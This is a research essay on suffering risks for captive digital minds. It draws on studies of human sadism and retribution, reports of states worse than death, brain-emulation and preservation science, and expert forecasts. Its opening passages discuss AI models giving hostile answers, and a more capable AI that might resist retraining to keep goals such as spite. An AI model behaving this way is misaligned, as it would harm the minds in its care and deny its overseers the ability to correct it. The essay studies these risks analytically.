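A controller would have to be consistently hostile to keep a mind from ever leaving. Suppose a captive asks an AI ten times to let it die, and the AI refuses only when it is in a hostile state. If the AI is hostile 27.7 per cent of the time and each answer is independent, the chance that it refuses all ten requests is 0.277¹⁰, or about three in a million. If it is hostile 62 per cent of the time, the chance is about 1 in 120. Real answers are not independent, since a model that has started to play a villain may keep doing so. But the calculation shows that a tendency to give hostile answers in a test is far from a settled will to keep someone captive. Occasional hostility could still cause a great deal of suffering to a mind that had no right to leave.

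Current models also can't protect a hostile character from their developers. OpenAI fixed the bug and trained new models, and researchers have returned hostile models to normal behaviour by adjusting a single internal pattern. A more capable AI might resist retraining and so keep whatever goals it had at the time. None of these experiments tests whether spite would survive until an AI could do that.

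The Center on Long-Term Risk report also discusses how far the goals an AI picks up early in training shape its later goals. If early goals persist, spite learned in competitive games could survive later training in polite behaviour, so developers would have to prevent it from the start. If later training overwrites early goals, developers have more chances to remove spite, but a single mistake late in training, such as a reversed sign, could also do more damage.

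## What human cruelty and reports of unbearable states show

No AI has ever held a captive for years, so this section draws on human cases. Some people who held captives for years wanted them to suffer, which bears on whether a controller would cause suffering on purpose. Other people have lived through paralysis, severe illness or decades of imprisonment, and some have said whether they would rather be dead. Their answers bear on whether a captive digital mind would want to die.

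### Cruelty in dictators and in students

Hitler, Stalin and Mao each gave detailed instructions for the torture or execution of particular victims, and Hitler and Mao seem to have enjoyed watching the results. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that people like this often gain power. They use "malevolent" for people with very high levels of narcissism, psychopathy, sadism or Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends). They imagine a dictator with an obedient AI and the technology to upload himself, who would never die and whom nobody could restrain.

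The historical evidence is weaker than these examples suggest. As Althaus and Baumann acknowledge, revolutions and lawless states make atrocities more likely and also help ruthless people rise, so a leader's personality may not be the main cause. Historians may also look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm. Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did far less harm, which suggests that personality matters, though they also ruled a more settled country.

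Milder cruelty is easier to study. In *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) asked 71 psychology students to choose one of four unpleasant jobs: killing live bugs in a grinder, helping someone else kill them, cleaning dirty toilets, or enduring ice water. A hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades. About 27 per cent chose to kill the bugs. Each extra point on a sadism scale, which measured agreement with statements such as "Hurting people is exciting", was associated with 3.4 times the odds of a crueller choice. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.1 to 10.8, so the true effect could be very small or very large. Without adjustments for gender and fear of bugs, the association was not statistically significant.

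Another experiment in the same paper is closer to captivity, because the victim never fought back. Another 71 students played a reaction game against an imaginary opponent, whom they could punish with a blast of noise whenever they won. Among the 32 who could do this without any extra work, sadism correlated at 0.57 with the strength and length of the blasts, and psychopathy had a similar correlation. The other 39 had to count letters in a page of nonsense before each blast. Sadism correlated at 0.40 with how often they did this, while psychopathy's correlation was 0.22 and not significant.

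Buckels and colleagues conclude that only sadists will work for the chance to hurt an innocent person. If they are right, the cost of running a captive mind might not deter a sadist. But the evidence for "only" is thin. After adjusting for the other traits, the link between sadism and working to hurt someone was only marginally significant (p = 0.08), and the published statistics imply that this analysis covered about 27 students. *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy* gives firmer evidence that sadism is linked to willingness to hurt people. Among roughly 380 people who read descriptions of someone causing emotional harm, everyday sadism had a correlation of 0.37 with self-reported willingness to do something similar, though the study did not measure whether they would actually do it.

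*What is malevolence?*, a review of research on malevolent traits, estimates that at least 2 per cent of people meet the criteria for psychopathy. It also cites a study of more than 37,000 people in which over 16 per cent agreed that they "would like to make some people suffer", even if they had to suffer too. Some of them may have been thinking of one person who had wronged them, so the figure doesn't mean that one person in six would torment a stranger.

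A digital sadist might not need a conscious victim. *Are everyday sadists specifically attracted to violent video games* reports that people with sadistic traits play more violent games, and that these games seem to reduce their bad moods, although the characters feel nothing. But *What is malevolence?* cites experiments suggesting that sadists care whether the victim is really suffering. Such a sadist would prefer an upload to a convincing fake that feels nothing, and might prefer an upload of someone they knew.

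### Punishment without an end

Retribution may be a more dangerous motive than sadism for long captivity. Someone who enjoys cruelty may get bored with it, but someone who believes that a captive deserves to suffer doesn't have to enjoy anything, and could set a punishment running and never look at it again. They would also have a reason to refuse to let the captive die, because death would let the wrongdoer escape. In *David Althaus's Shortform*, Althaus also suspects that retribution is the greater worry, because fanatics may count everyone outside their ideology as a wrongdoer.

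*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines a fanatic by three traits: absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil, and a willingness to use any means. It attributes eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800 largely to fanaticism, along with 69 per cent of deaths from mass violence in that period. These figures depend on many debatable classifications and count only intentional killing. One commenter on the paper objected that mainstream ideologies can be just as deadly, citing the killing of between 500,000 and a million people in Indonesia in 1965–66 with Western encouragement. Whether their ideology is called fanatical or mainstream, controllers who are sure that a captive deserves to suffer have the same reason to keep inflicting suffering.

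The essay also describes a survey of 1,084 people in six countries about endless punishment. It counted respondents who gave all of the following answers:

- If hell did not exist, people should create it to punish evil people with extreme suffering forever.
- Evil people should suffer unbearable pain "forever".
- At least 1 per cent of humanity deserves this.

Between 11 and 14 per cent of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan gave all three answers, as did 19 to 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. One per cent of humanity is about 80 million people.

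If the six samples were the same size, each had about 180 people, and a result of 20 per cent could be wrong by six points in either direction. Agreeing with a statement about hell has no consequences for the respondent, and some respondents may have been repeating a religious doctrine that they would never want a government to carry out. A minority this size could still matter if a few of its members gained control of the necessary technology.

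In the 2013 blog post *Enhanced punishment*, the philosopher Rebecca Roache considered how technology might lengthen prison sentences. She was responding to a case in which an English court had given a couple at least 30 years for murdering a four-year-old boy, a sentence many people thought too short. She discussed several methods without recommending them, including extending prisoners' lives, giving them drugs that distort their sense of time, and running uploads of them fast enough to serve a 1,000-year sentence in eight and a half hours.

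Her last example would remove several safeguards. Long prison sentences now give time for appeals, new evidence, pardons and changes of government. No court could hear an appeal in eight and a half hours, and the state would have to feed and guard the prisoner for only that long. Some courts already limit endless punishment. In July 2013 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that a life sentence must leave some possibility of review and release, but a court can enforce such a rule only if it knows that the prisoner exists.

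### Convenience, and when restraint fails

People do much of their large-scale harm without wishing to hurt anyone. Sotala and Gloor discuss Ben West's argument that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". Farmers and their customers want cheap meat, and the suffering of billions of animals is a side effect. If meat grown from cells became cheaper, much of that suffering would end without anybody becoming kinder. Machines likewise reduced the demand for forced labour. Althaus and Baumann concede that many of the world's biggest problems come mainly from incompetence, irrationality, indifference and failures of coordination.

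This is a good reason to expect few cruel controllers, but it is less reassuring about what those few would do. Convenience also offers no protection when cruelty is the product. Sotala and Gloor imagine game worlds full of conscious characters who exist for players to fight. Players of today's games often kill thousands of opponents each, so the victims could greatly outnumber the players. However, the victims would mostly be novel digital minds, and most would die quickly.

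Today, many things stop a sadist from keeping someone captive for life. Victims have families who look for them, neighbours notice, and police can search a house. The captor also has to feed the victim and eventually grows old. Groups can evade these restraints for a while. Sotala and Gloor mention Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that kidnapped, imprisoned and tortured members who tried to leave. But the cult needed buildings and many accomplices, and the police eventually raided it.

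Private control of digital minds would remove most of these restraints if the owner had enough hardware, nobody could inspect it, and the captive could not contact anyone outside. A copied mind is especially exposed because nobody will report it missing if the original person is still alive and well.

The owner might also feel less reluctance to hurt an upload. *Sadism and Personality Disorders* reviews evidence that people are less aggressive towards someone who shares their first name or birthday, and that treating people as objects leads to denying their moral status. Having a human face and history might help an upload, but an owner could hide both. *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing* describes an experiment in which people ran a machine they believed was crushing ladybirds, and felt less bad when they were further removed from the killing. An owner who only has to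 start a program is about as remote as possible.

Shared institutions and private control also differ in whose character matters. Under a working legal system, a captive's treatment depends largely on what most people will tolerate. If every owner has absolute power, it depends on the worst owner. Suppose each owner independently has a one-in-a-million chance of keeping a human mind in lasting torment. That figure is a guess. With *n* owners, the chance that at least one does so is:

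1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

If we guess that one owner in a million would create a private hell, the chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent with a million owners and over 99.99 per cent with ten million. With 8 billion owners, the same guess implies about 8,000 private hells, each run by someone with the resources of a whole world. This is why Sotala and Gloor worry about an AI that gives everyone a planet or a galaxy with no rules. A rule that let an outsider inspect each territory, or let any mind leave it, would remove most of the danger even if no one's character improved.

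Unrestricted ownership is only one possible arrangement. If uploads remain expensive, a few states and companies will hold them, and more people will probably be watching what they do. But the character of each controller will matter more. Althaus and Baumann want to screen the first people to be uploaded, since copies of one malevolent person might end up running much of a digital society. They admit that no reliable test exists, and a clever candidate could lie on today's questionnaires.

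### States that people call worse than death

A captive needs a way to die only if life becomes worse than death. In *States Worse Than Death Among Hospitalized Patients With Serious Illnesses* (2016), Rubin, Buehler and Halpern asked 180 seriously ill hospital patients to compare various states with death. Nearly 70 per cent rated bowel and bladder incontinence as equal to or worse than death. Majorities said the same of relying on a feeding tube and of being unable to get out of bed.

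These were mostly predictions about conditions the patients weren't in. Sotala and Gloor make the same point, and add that some people in terrible conditions do choose euthanasia where the law allows it. Such choices are stronger evidence that life can become worse than death, at least in the judgement of the person living it. They don't show how common such lives are, because most people with the same illnesses don't ask to die.

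People with locked-in syndrome provide the most striking evidence on the other side. They are conscious but almost completely paralysed, and many can communicate only by moving their eyes. Bruno and colleagues surveyed members of a French patients' association in *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome patients* (2011). Of the 65 whose answers they could analyse, 47 said they were happy and 18 unhappy. Only 7 per cent wanted euthanasia, and those who had been locked in longer were more likely to be happy.

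The researchers had invited 168 people, and the most miserable may have been the least likely to reply. If everyone missing from the analysis was unhappy, the happy share falls from 72 per cent to 28 per cent. The survey also could not include patients who had refused life support and died. Still, even 28 per cent is far more than most healthy people would predict, which is a reason to distrust confident claims that a physically confined life must be unbearable.

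Sotala and Gloor cite similar findings from the slums of Calcutta, where residents reported higher life satisfaction than outsiders might expect. But someone can be satisfied with life and still feel bad much of the time. Adaptation is also often incomplete. On average, people never fully regain their earlier well-being after disability, widowhood or divorce, whereas the boost from a marriage or a new job fades almost completely.

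How well people adapt depends as much on what they have to help them as on what they must adapt to. The slum residents spoke of children, marriage and prayer. Many locked-in patients have families and carers who want them to be comfortable. The research that Sotala and Gloor cite links people's daily feelings to autonomy, respect and having someone to count on in an emergency. An indifferent controller might leave a captive some of these things by accident, especially if it held many captives together, but a cruel one could take away whatever helped. The locked-in survey is therefore fairly good evidence that confinement alone need not make life worse than death, but poor evidence about confinement by someone who wants the captive to suffer.

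### Where the human evidence runs out

Human bodies limit cruelty. A person in extreme pain may faint, exhaustion dulls attention, and illness or injury eventually kills a neglected captive. A faithful upload might model the fainting and exhaustion, but a controller could edit them out or restore the mind to a rested state. Resetting the mind could also undo any adaptation to the suffering. Sotala and Gloor raise the further possibility of mental states worse than any that human biology allows, and we could not learn from human reports how bad those would be.

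Human cruelty is also limited because captors die and their anger can fade. Within weeks of Stalin's death in March 1953, his successors announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. An uploaded dictator might never die, and an automated system could continue a punishment after the anger that led to it had faded.

The longest human cases are also very short compared with the captivity in question. Albert Woodfox spent about 43 years in solitary confinement in Louisiana before his release in 2016, and afterwards he wrote a book and gave lectures. A thousand subjective years would be more than 20 times as long. Human cases can't show whether a mind held that long would grow used to captivity, go mad or stop caring. Nobody knows whether the way a human brain stores memories would keep working for a thousand years, and an upload that copied it faithfully might break down even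 if its controller did nothing to cause it.

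## Laboratory evidence on copying and rebuilding a human mind

The largest brain anyone has fully mapped, that of an adult fruit fly, has about 140,000 neurons (nerve cells), while a human brain has about 86 billion. Rebuilding a mind, unlike copying one, does not require the person's brain. AI systems can already imitate how particular people answer questions, but this is much easier than rebuilding their minds.

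Making an upload takes three steps:

1. Technicians preserve the brain, cut it into slices tens of millionths of a millimetre thick, and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. This destroys the brain.
2. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a wiring diagram, or *connectome*, of the neurons and the synapses that connect them. Modellers also need each cell's properties, such as how strongly it affects its neighbours, and the images show little of this.
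3. A computer calculates how signals travel through the diagram. Researchers compare the result with recordings from living brains, and may connect the model to a simulated body.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which behaves like a brain for the same internal reasons, from a simulation, which only has to produce similar behaviour. The report surveys progress on each step towards brain emulation in five species.

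| Animal | Neurons | Human brain is larger by a factor of | Wiring diagram | Computer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | 290 million | Complete | Part of the nervous system, with simple crawling |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | 860,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way | Mostly single circuits |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | 610,000 | Complete | Whole brain, with simplified neurons |
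| Mouse | 70 million | 1,200 | About 0.2 per cent of the brain | Parts of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 | About 0.00007 per cent, mostly uncorrected | Human-sized networks without any person's actual wiring |

### Mapping a brain

In 1979 Francis Crick said it was impossible to get the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain along with the firing of all its neurons. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues came close in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025). They recorded about 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched videos, then cut the same piece of brain into nearly 28,000 slices, which five microscopes took about six months to image. The reconstruction contains more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, but people have checked only some of the reconstructed neurons.

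At that rate, the same five microscopes would need more than 600,000 years to image a human brain. A much larger facility could divide up the imaging, but correcting the diagram would still be a huge job. The largest human sample mapped in this detail is also about a cubic millimetre. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, software found about 16,000 cells, and people had corrected only 104 of those in the original release. Each neuron took an expert over three and a half hours to correct. At that speed, correcting 86 billion neurons would take about 150 million working years.

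Better software is reducing this labour. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first roundworm diagram to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. Even at $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace.

Recording a brain's activity is harder still. No method can yet record more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons individually at the same time, even in the roundworm. During human brain surgery, researchers have recorded up to about 100 neurons at once with a single probe, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues think it may never be possible to record all of a human brain's individual neurons. If so, modellers would have to infer each neuron's behaviour from its structure and chemistry, which nobody can yet do reliably.

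### What the roundworm and the fly have shown

Research on the roundworm shows that a wiring diagram isn't enough to reproduce a brain. Researchers published the worm's first diagram in 1986, after 15 years of work, by combining images from several worms. Almost four decades later, a model called BAAIWorm reproduced the worm's zigzag crawling using 136 of its 300 neurons. For most of that time, researchers had no good way to record or stimulate the neurons of a moving worm. When a team later measured how signals passed between more than 23,000 pairs of neurons, the results often differed from predictions based on the diagram, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside their synapses.

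Another difficulty is that as many as 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. Researchers don't know how much these differences affect the worm's behaviour, but someone trying to upload a particular person couldn't fill the gaps with a standard human wiring diagram.

Fly models have done better. In 2024 Philip Shiu and his colleagues simulated more than 127,000 fly neurons and 50 million synapses, adjusting only one number, the overall strength of the synapses. The model was right in 91 per cent of the 164 predictions they could check against experiments, mostly about feeding and grooming. This is good evidence that wiring alone explains some behaviour. But the model's neurons never fire spontaneously, and it leaves out direct electrical connections between cells and most of the effects of chemicals that change how whole circuits behave.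 The experiments also did not test whether the model had any particular fly's memories.

In March 2026 a startup called Eon Systems claimed to have gone further. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* describes Eon's video, in which a virtual fly searches a sandpit for banana beside a moving pattern of dots that resembles a fly's brain. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the brain model is based on Shiu's and, according to Eon, has over 125,000 neurons. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) quotes Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, calling the result "a real uploaded animal".

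The Carboncopies Foundation, which supports brain emulation research, rejected the claim. Its *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* explains that the virtual body already contained routines for walking and grooming, and the brain model only switched them on. Even random signals might have made such a body behave like a fly. The dots in the video came from a separate model of the fly's visual system, which wasn't a copy of any individual's brain. To support its claim, Eon would have to show that activity inside the model matches activity inside a living fly. A true upload should also have the original fly's memories.

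The criticism seems right, although connecting the existing models to a body was a useful experiment. Other researchers are testing the wiring more directly. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) builds the fly's connectome into the program that moves a simulated body. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) adds the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, and reports behaviour without training the model. According to The Decoder, Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, which would mean going from 125,000 neurons to 70 million.

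### Whether computers are large enough

Computers are closer to human scale than brain maps are. *FPGAFly* (2026) fits a fly connectome of about 166,700 neurons onto a single chip. A Chinese project called the Digital Twin Brain has simulated 86 billion simplified neurons, as many as a person has, on about 14,000 graphics chips, running 65 to 119 times slower than real time. But it took its connections from medical scans that divide the brain into three-millimetre cubes, each containing nearly two million neurons on average, so the model lacks a human brain's detailed wiring.

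*Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) estimates that storing the strengths of a human brain's 10¹⁵ synapses would take about a petabyte, or a million gigabytes. Simplified models at that scale need some of the world's largest computers, and models with more realistic neurons or synapses could easily exceed those computers' capacity.

### Preserving a brain by chemicals or cold

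If a brain can be preserved well enough, the person does not have to live until scanning works. Chemical fixation uses substances such as formaldehyde to link proteins and hold the tissue in place. According to the research roadmap *Biostasis*, this preserves the shape of cells very well but alters their molecules. A fixed brain is therefore a better candidate for scanning than for revival.

Chemical fixation also distorts the shape of brain tissue. *Ultrastructural analysis of adult mouse neocortex comparing aldehyde perfusion with cryo fixation* (Korogod, Petersen and Knott, 2015) compared chemical fixation with very rapid freezing. The chemically fixed tissue had less space between its cells and fewer packets of signalling chemicals in position at its synapses. These differences could mislead someone estimating a synapse's strength.

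Storage causes further losses. Fixed brains kept in fluid can hold their shape for decades, but some molecules gradually become undetectable to the antibodies that laboratories use to find them. *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains* (Garrood, Keberle and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to store whole fixed brains below freezing instead.

Cold preservation without fixatives aims to keep brain tissue able to work again. Ordinary freezing forms ice that damages cells, so researchers replace some of the brain's water with protective chemicals and cool the brain until it turns to glass, which is called *vitrification*. The chemicals can be toxic, and they draw water out of cells. The review *Structural brain preservation* lists an experiment in which the fine structure of thin rat brain slices looked essentially the same as in untreated tissue. In whole rabbit brains, the cells had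 shrunk and the images were hard to interpret.

German, Akdas and colleagues (2026) showed that some function can survive as well. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, they vitrified slices of mouse brain and whole mouse brains. After rewarming, the hippocampus, a region important for memory, recovered for a short time. *Scientists Successfully Freeze and Rewarm Mouse Brain Slices* adds that the recovery was incomplete and that the protective chemical caused some of the damage.

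The experiment shows that circuits can work again after vitrification, but not that any of the mouse's memories survived. In BBC Science Focus' *We're closer than ever to bringing back life from cryogenic freezing*, German calls it "a proof of principle in neural cryobiology, not a demonstration of whole-organism cryostasis". Protective chemicals can soak into a thin slice from every side, but they have to reach the tissue of a whole brain through its blood vessels, and the blood-brain barrier keeps most of them out. A large brain may also crack or form ice if it warms unevenly. Both problems would be much worse in a human brain, which has more than 2,000 times the volume of a mouse's.

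### Rebuilding a person from records

A reconstruction avoids all these difficulties but starts with far less information. Zanichelli and colleagues note that a language model trained on someone's diary would probably invent any childhood memory the diary left out, whereas an upload would either have the memory or lack it.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tested how well a language model can imitate specific people. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The researchers then gave a language model each transcript and asked it to answer survey questions as that person would. According to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), the study found that the imitations matched people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as people matched their own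 answers two weeks later.

The current version of the study uses a newer model and gives the underlying figures for the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes.

| Source of the predicted answers | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Language model given age, sex and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Language model given the interview | 69.4% |
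| Decision trees trained on other people's answers | 72.6% |
| Language model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Language model also trained on other people's answers | 75.2% |
| The same people, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on interviews alone are now 87 per cent as accurate as people are at repeating their own answers. Predicting the most common answer every time, with no knowledge of the individuals, would score 75 per cent on the same measure. The interviews close only half the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency, and adding the surveys closes about two-thirds.

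Park and colleagues also repeated a test that Peng and colleagues had devised for "digital twins", AI imitations of individuals. A model given only someone's demographic details agreed more often with a generic imitation than with the real person. When given interviews and surveys, it agreed with the person 73 per cent of the time and with the generic imitation 64 per cent. The records therefore contain some information about the individual that the model can use, but they didn't help it predict how participants would behave in games played for real money, where it did no better than guessing the average choice.

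Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the model had rebuilt anyone's mind. Decision trees, which sort people by their answers to other questions, did almost as well as the best prompted language model, and nobody thinks they contain a copy of the participant. When the researchers removed 80 per cent of each interview, the language model's accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. If a participant mentions being a full-time student, for example, the model can infer that they probably have no supervisor at work without needing their memories or feelings.

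The same language model imitated all 1,052 people, and only the information in its instructions changed. If the model has experiences, matching a participant's answers gives no reason to think those experiences are like the participant's. The average transcript contains about 6,500 words, or about 40 kilobytes of text. A petabyte of synapse strengths is about 25 billion times as much. Recordings of a whole life would narrow the gap, but they would still hold only what the person said and did, which many different brains could have produced.

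### How a superintelligent AI might change the prospects

Any account of what a superintelligent AI could do here is conjecture. *Revival of Alcor Patients* (Merkle, 2018) offers an optimistic one. Merkle advocates cryonics, the practice of storing people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them, and Alcor is an organisation that does this. He imagines a grid of microscopic probes that records the position of every atom in a frozen brain, working through about a millimetre a day, so a whole brain would take around 100 days. At his proposed spacing, a grid wide enough to cover the brain would need about two trillion probes, and nobody has built anything like it.

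Merkle expects AI to repair damaged parts of the scan using information that survives elsewhere in the brain. He accepts that this has a limit, because with enough damage the data would fit more than one original brain. A superintelligence would face the same limit, though it might recover much more than people could before reaching it.

AI has already made neurons much cheaper to trace, so it's reasonable to expect more such progress. A superintelligent AI might also design faster microscopes, or learn from animal experiments how a neuron's structure determines its behaviour. It would still have to build the equipment and run the experiments, and nobody knows how long that would take. If it succeeded, it could probably upload living people and those whose brains were well preserved.

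The AI would have much less to work with if someone had left only records. It could combine a diary with photographs, DNA and relatives' memories, and rule out many of the minds that might have written the diary. But if the remaining candidates differed only in what they privately remembered or felt, the AI couldn't work out which one was right, even if it were more intelligent.

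## What experts and forecasters expect

Laboratory results show how far uploading has come, but not whether or when it will succeed, so several researchers have asked specialists for their best guesses. Nobody can check these guesses yet, but they show what specialists expect and how widely they disagree.

### Whether and when digital minds will exist

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in early 2025: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, 7 professional forecasters, and 4 people with no specific expertise. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and told participants to consider only those that could benefit or suffer at least roughly as much as a typical human.

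The median participant thought there was a 90 per cent chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73 per cent chance that someone will create one. The middle half of the estimates for creation spanned 20 percentage points. The median estimate of the chance that a digital mind will exist was 20 per cent by 2030, 40 per cent by 2040, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100. Many participants lowered their estimates to allow for a catastrophe that stops anyone from building digital minds, so their estimates would presumably be higher if they assumed no such catastrophe.

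The main bias is that most participants had some connection to effective altruism, AI safety or the online forum LessWrong, where people tend to take digital minds seriously. The median estimate for 2040 was about 50 per cent among both the digital-minds researchers and the AI specialists, 35 per cent among the academics and only 15 per cent among the forecasters. Seven forecasters are too few for a firm comparison, but a panel made up mostly of forecasters might have produced a very different overall estimate.

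In a larger survey that Caviola helped to run, the median estimate among 582 AI researchers was a 25 per cent chance that AI systems with subjective experience will exist by 2034 and a 70 per cent chance by 2100.

### Brain emulations and machine-learning systems

Caviola and Saad also asked which kinds of computer system could in principle have experiences and which kind would be the first digital mind. The table gives the median answers.

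| Type of system | Could have experiences in principle | Will be the first digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Brain simulation | 88% | 15% |
| Machine-learning system | 70% | 50% |
| Other, such as brain-inspired chips or quantum computers | 85% | 10% |
| None, because nobody ever creates a digital mind | – | 20% |

Participants thought brain simulations were the most likely to be conscious but unlikely to come first. They pointed out that large brain-simulation projects had missed their goals and that investors now prefer machine learning. Some expected advanced AI to speed up emulation, so uploads would arrive after human-level AI.

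The 15 per cent includes simulations of animal brains, so the chance that the first digital mind is a human upload should be lower. But a human upload could also come decades after other digital minds, and Caviola and Saad did not ask how likely it is that anyone will ever make one.

### How many there might be, and how they would fare

For their questions about numbers and welfare, Caviola and Saad told participants to assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040. The answers are therefore weak evidence about uploads. One question was how long it would take digital minds collectively to match the *welfare capacity* (the capacity to be benefited or harmed) of a given number of humans.

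| Equivalent number of humans | Median years after the first digital mind | Mean years, leaving out answers of "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 12.9 |
| 1 million | 2 | 33.2 |
| 1 billion | 5 | 89.2 |
| 1 trillion | 10 | 497.6 |

The means are much higher because a few participants expected growth to take centuries or longer. Even the median forecast of ten years to reach a trillion would require far better hardware, far more energy or minds that need much less computing. If each mind needed 10¹⁵ operations a second, a trillion of them running on H100 chips would draw 700 terawatts, roughly 35 times humanity's current rate of energy use. One participant argued that computing power and software efficiency together were already growing more than tenfold a year.

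Welfare capacity measures how much a population could suffer or flourish, but not which it will do. The median forecast for digital minds' overall welfare after ten years was 5, just above neutral, on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive). Only 52 participants answered, and about 20 per cent expected a negative total. Optimists thought developers might design digital minds to be happy, partly because happy ones might work better. Pessimists expected neglect, mistreatment and suffering during training.

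Total welfare could be positive even if there is a great deal of misery. Caviola and Saad note that human history, similarly, may have been good overall but has included many catastrophes.

The survey's median participant also expected companies to produce 65 per cent of digital minds and governments 15 per cent, which gives some indication of who might control them. The producer may not stay in control, however, since a customer could run a copy privately.

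### Whether a preserved brain could become an upload

For *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists in late 2024 on a question more closely related to capturing a human mind. Some had published on the physical basis of memory, and the rest had presented at a computational neuroscience conference. About 12 per cent of those invited from the first group and 7 per cent from the second replied, and roughly a quarter of those who replied did not finish.

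The researchers asked participants to imagine having a detailed structural map of one animal's preserved brain, along with recordings of brain activity from other members of its species. Participants estimated the probability that these could in theory be used to make an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memory behaviour. The median estimate was 40 per cent, rising to 62 per cent if researchers had also recorded from that animal's own brain cells.

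Respondents were deeply divided on a related question, whether a preserved brain would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median estimate was 41 per cent, but answers clustered around 10 and 75 per cent. The memory specialists gave a median of 30 per cent and the conference group 50 per cent, though that difference could be due to chance.

All these figures assume ideal preservation, so they don't apply to someone whose brain has deteriorated for hours after death. They also don't apply directly to people, because the question was about an animal. In a later paper, the same researchers described the result as a 40 per cent chance of preserving "an individual's brain" well enough for at least one possible method of revival, which is a broader claim than the one the neuroscientists had considered.

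In *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie asked 334 American doctors about a hypothetical human patient who is preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest and whose brain is shown by tests to be intact down to its synapses. The doctors gave a median chance of 25.5 per cent that enough of the patient's memory and personality survived for revival to be technologically possible, even in the distant future. When asked more generally about revival after preservation, 28 per cent of the doctors found it plausible and 47 per cent implausible.

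Few doctors study how brains store memories, so their answers are weaker evidence than the neuroscientists'. The doctors were also paid volunteers from an online platform, and their invitation mentioned preservation after death, which may have attracted people interested in it. The invitation to neuroscientists mentioned only memory. Kendziorra works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which researches preservation, and Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book advocating it. Independent researchers should repeat the surveys, though neither fact invalidates them.

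The neuroscientists also estimated when someone would first emulate a whole human brain. The median participant gave a 10 per cent chance by 2075, 50 per cent by 2125 and 90 per cent by 2200. These dates are rough because the answer options skipped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. If this median and that of Caviola and Saad's survey are both roughly right, novel digital minds could exist for about 75 years before the first upload. A superintelligent AI could shorten that gap considerably.

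### What the public believes

Public opinion could affect whether governments protect digital minds. Caviola and Saad cite two polls from 2025. In one, 25 per cent of people thought AI could someday have "real feelings", 44 per cent thought it never could and 31 per cent were unsure. In the other, 38 per cent thought AI sentience was possible, 24 per cent thought it impossible and 38 per cent were uncertain. Differences in wording may explain part of the gap.

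The first poll also included a question about uploads and other very human-like systems. Even when participants imagined that all relevant experts considered such a system conscious, most doubted that it would have much experience. If that attitude lasted, the public might have little sympathy for a captive upload even if all those experts considered it conscious.

Caviola (2025) warns in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* against extrapolating from current polls, because most people have not thought much about the subject and could change their minds as they form attachments to AI systems. These polls also don't show how many people would want to be uploaded themselves.

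### Why "extremely bad" does not mean suffering

The best-known forecasts of AI disaster come from AI Impacts, which has surveyed researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 people who had published at leading AI venues. About 10 per cent responded, and the analysis covered 1,580 of them. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

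The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean answer was 18.3 per cent and the median was 10 per cent, up from a median of 5 per cent in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which covered 2,778 researchers. Across three versions of the question in the latest survey, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

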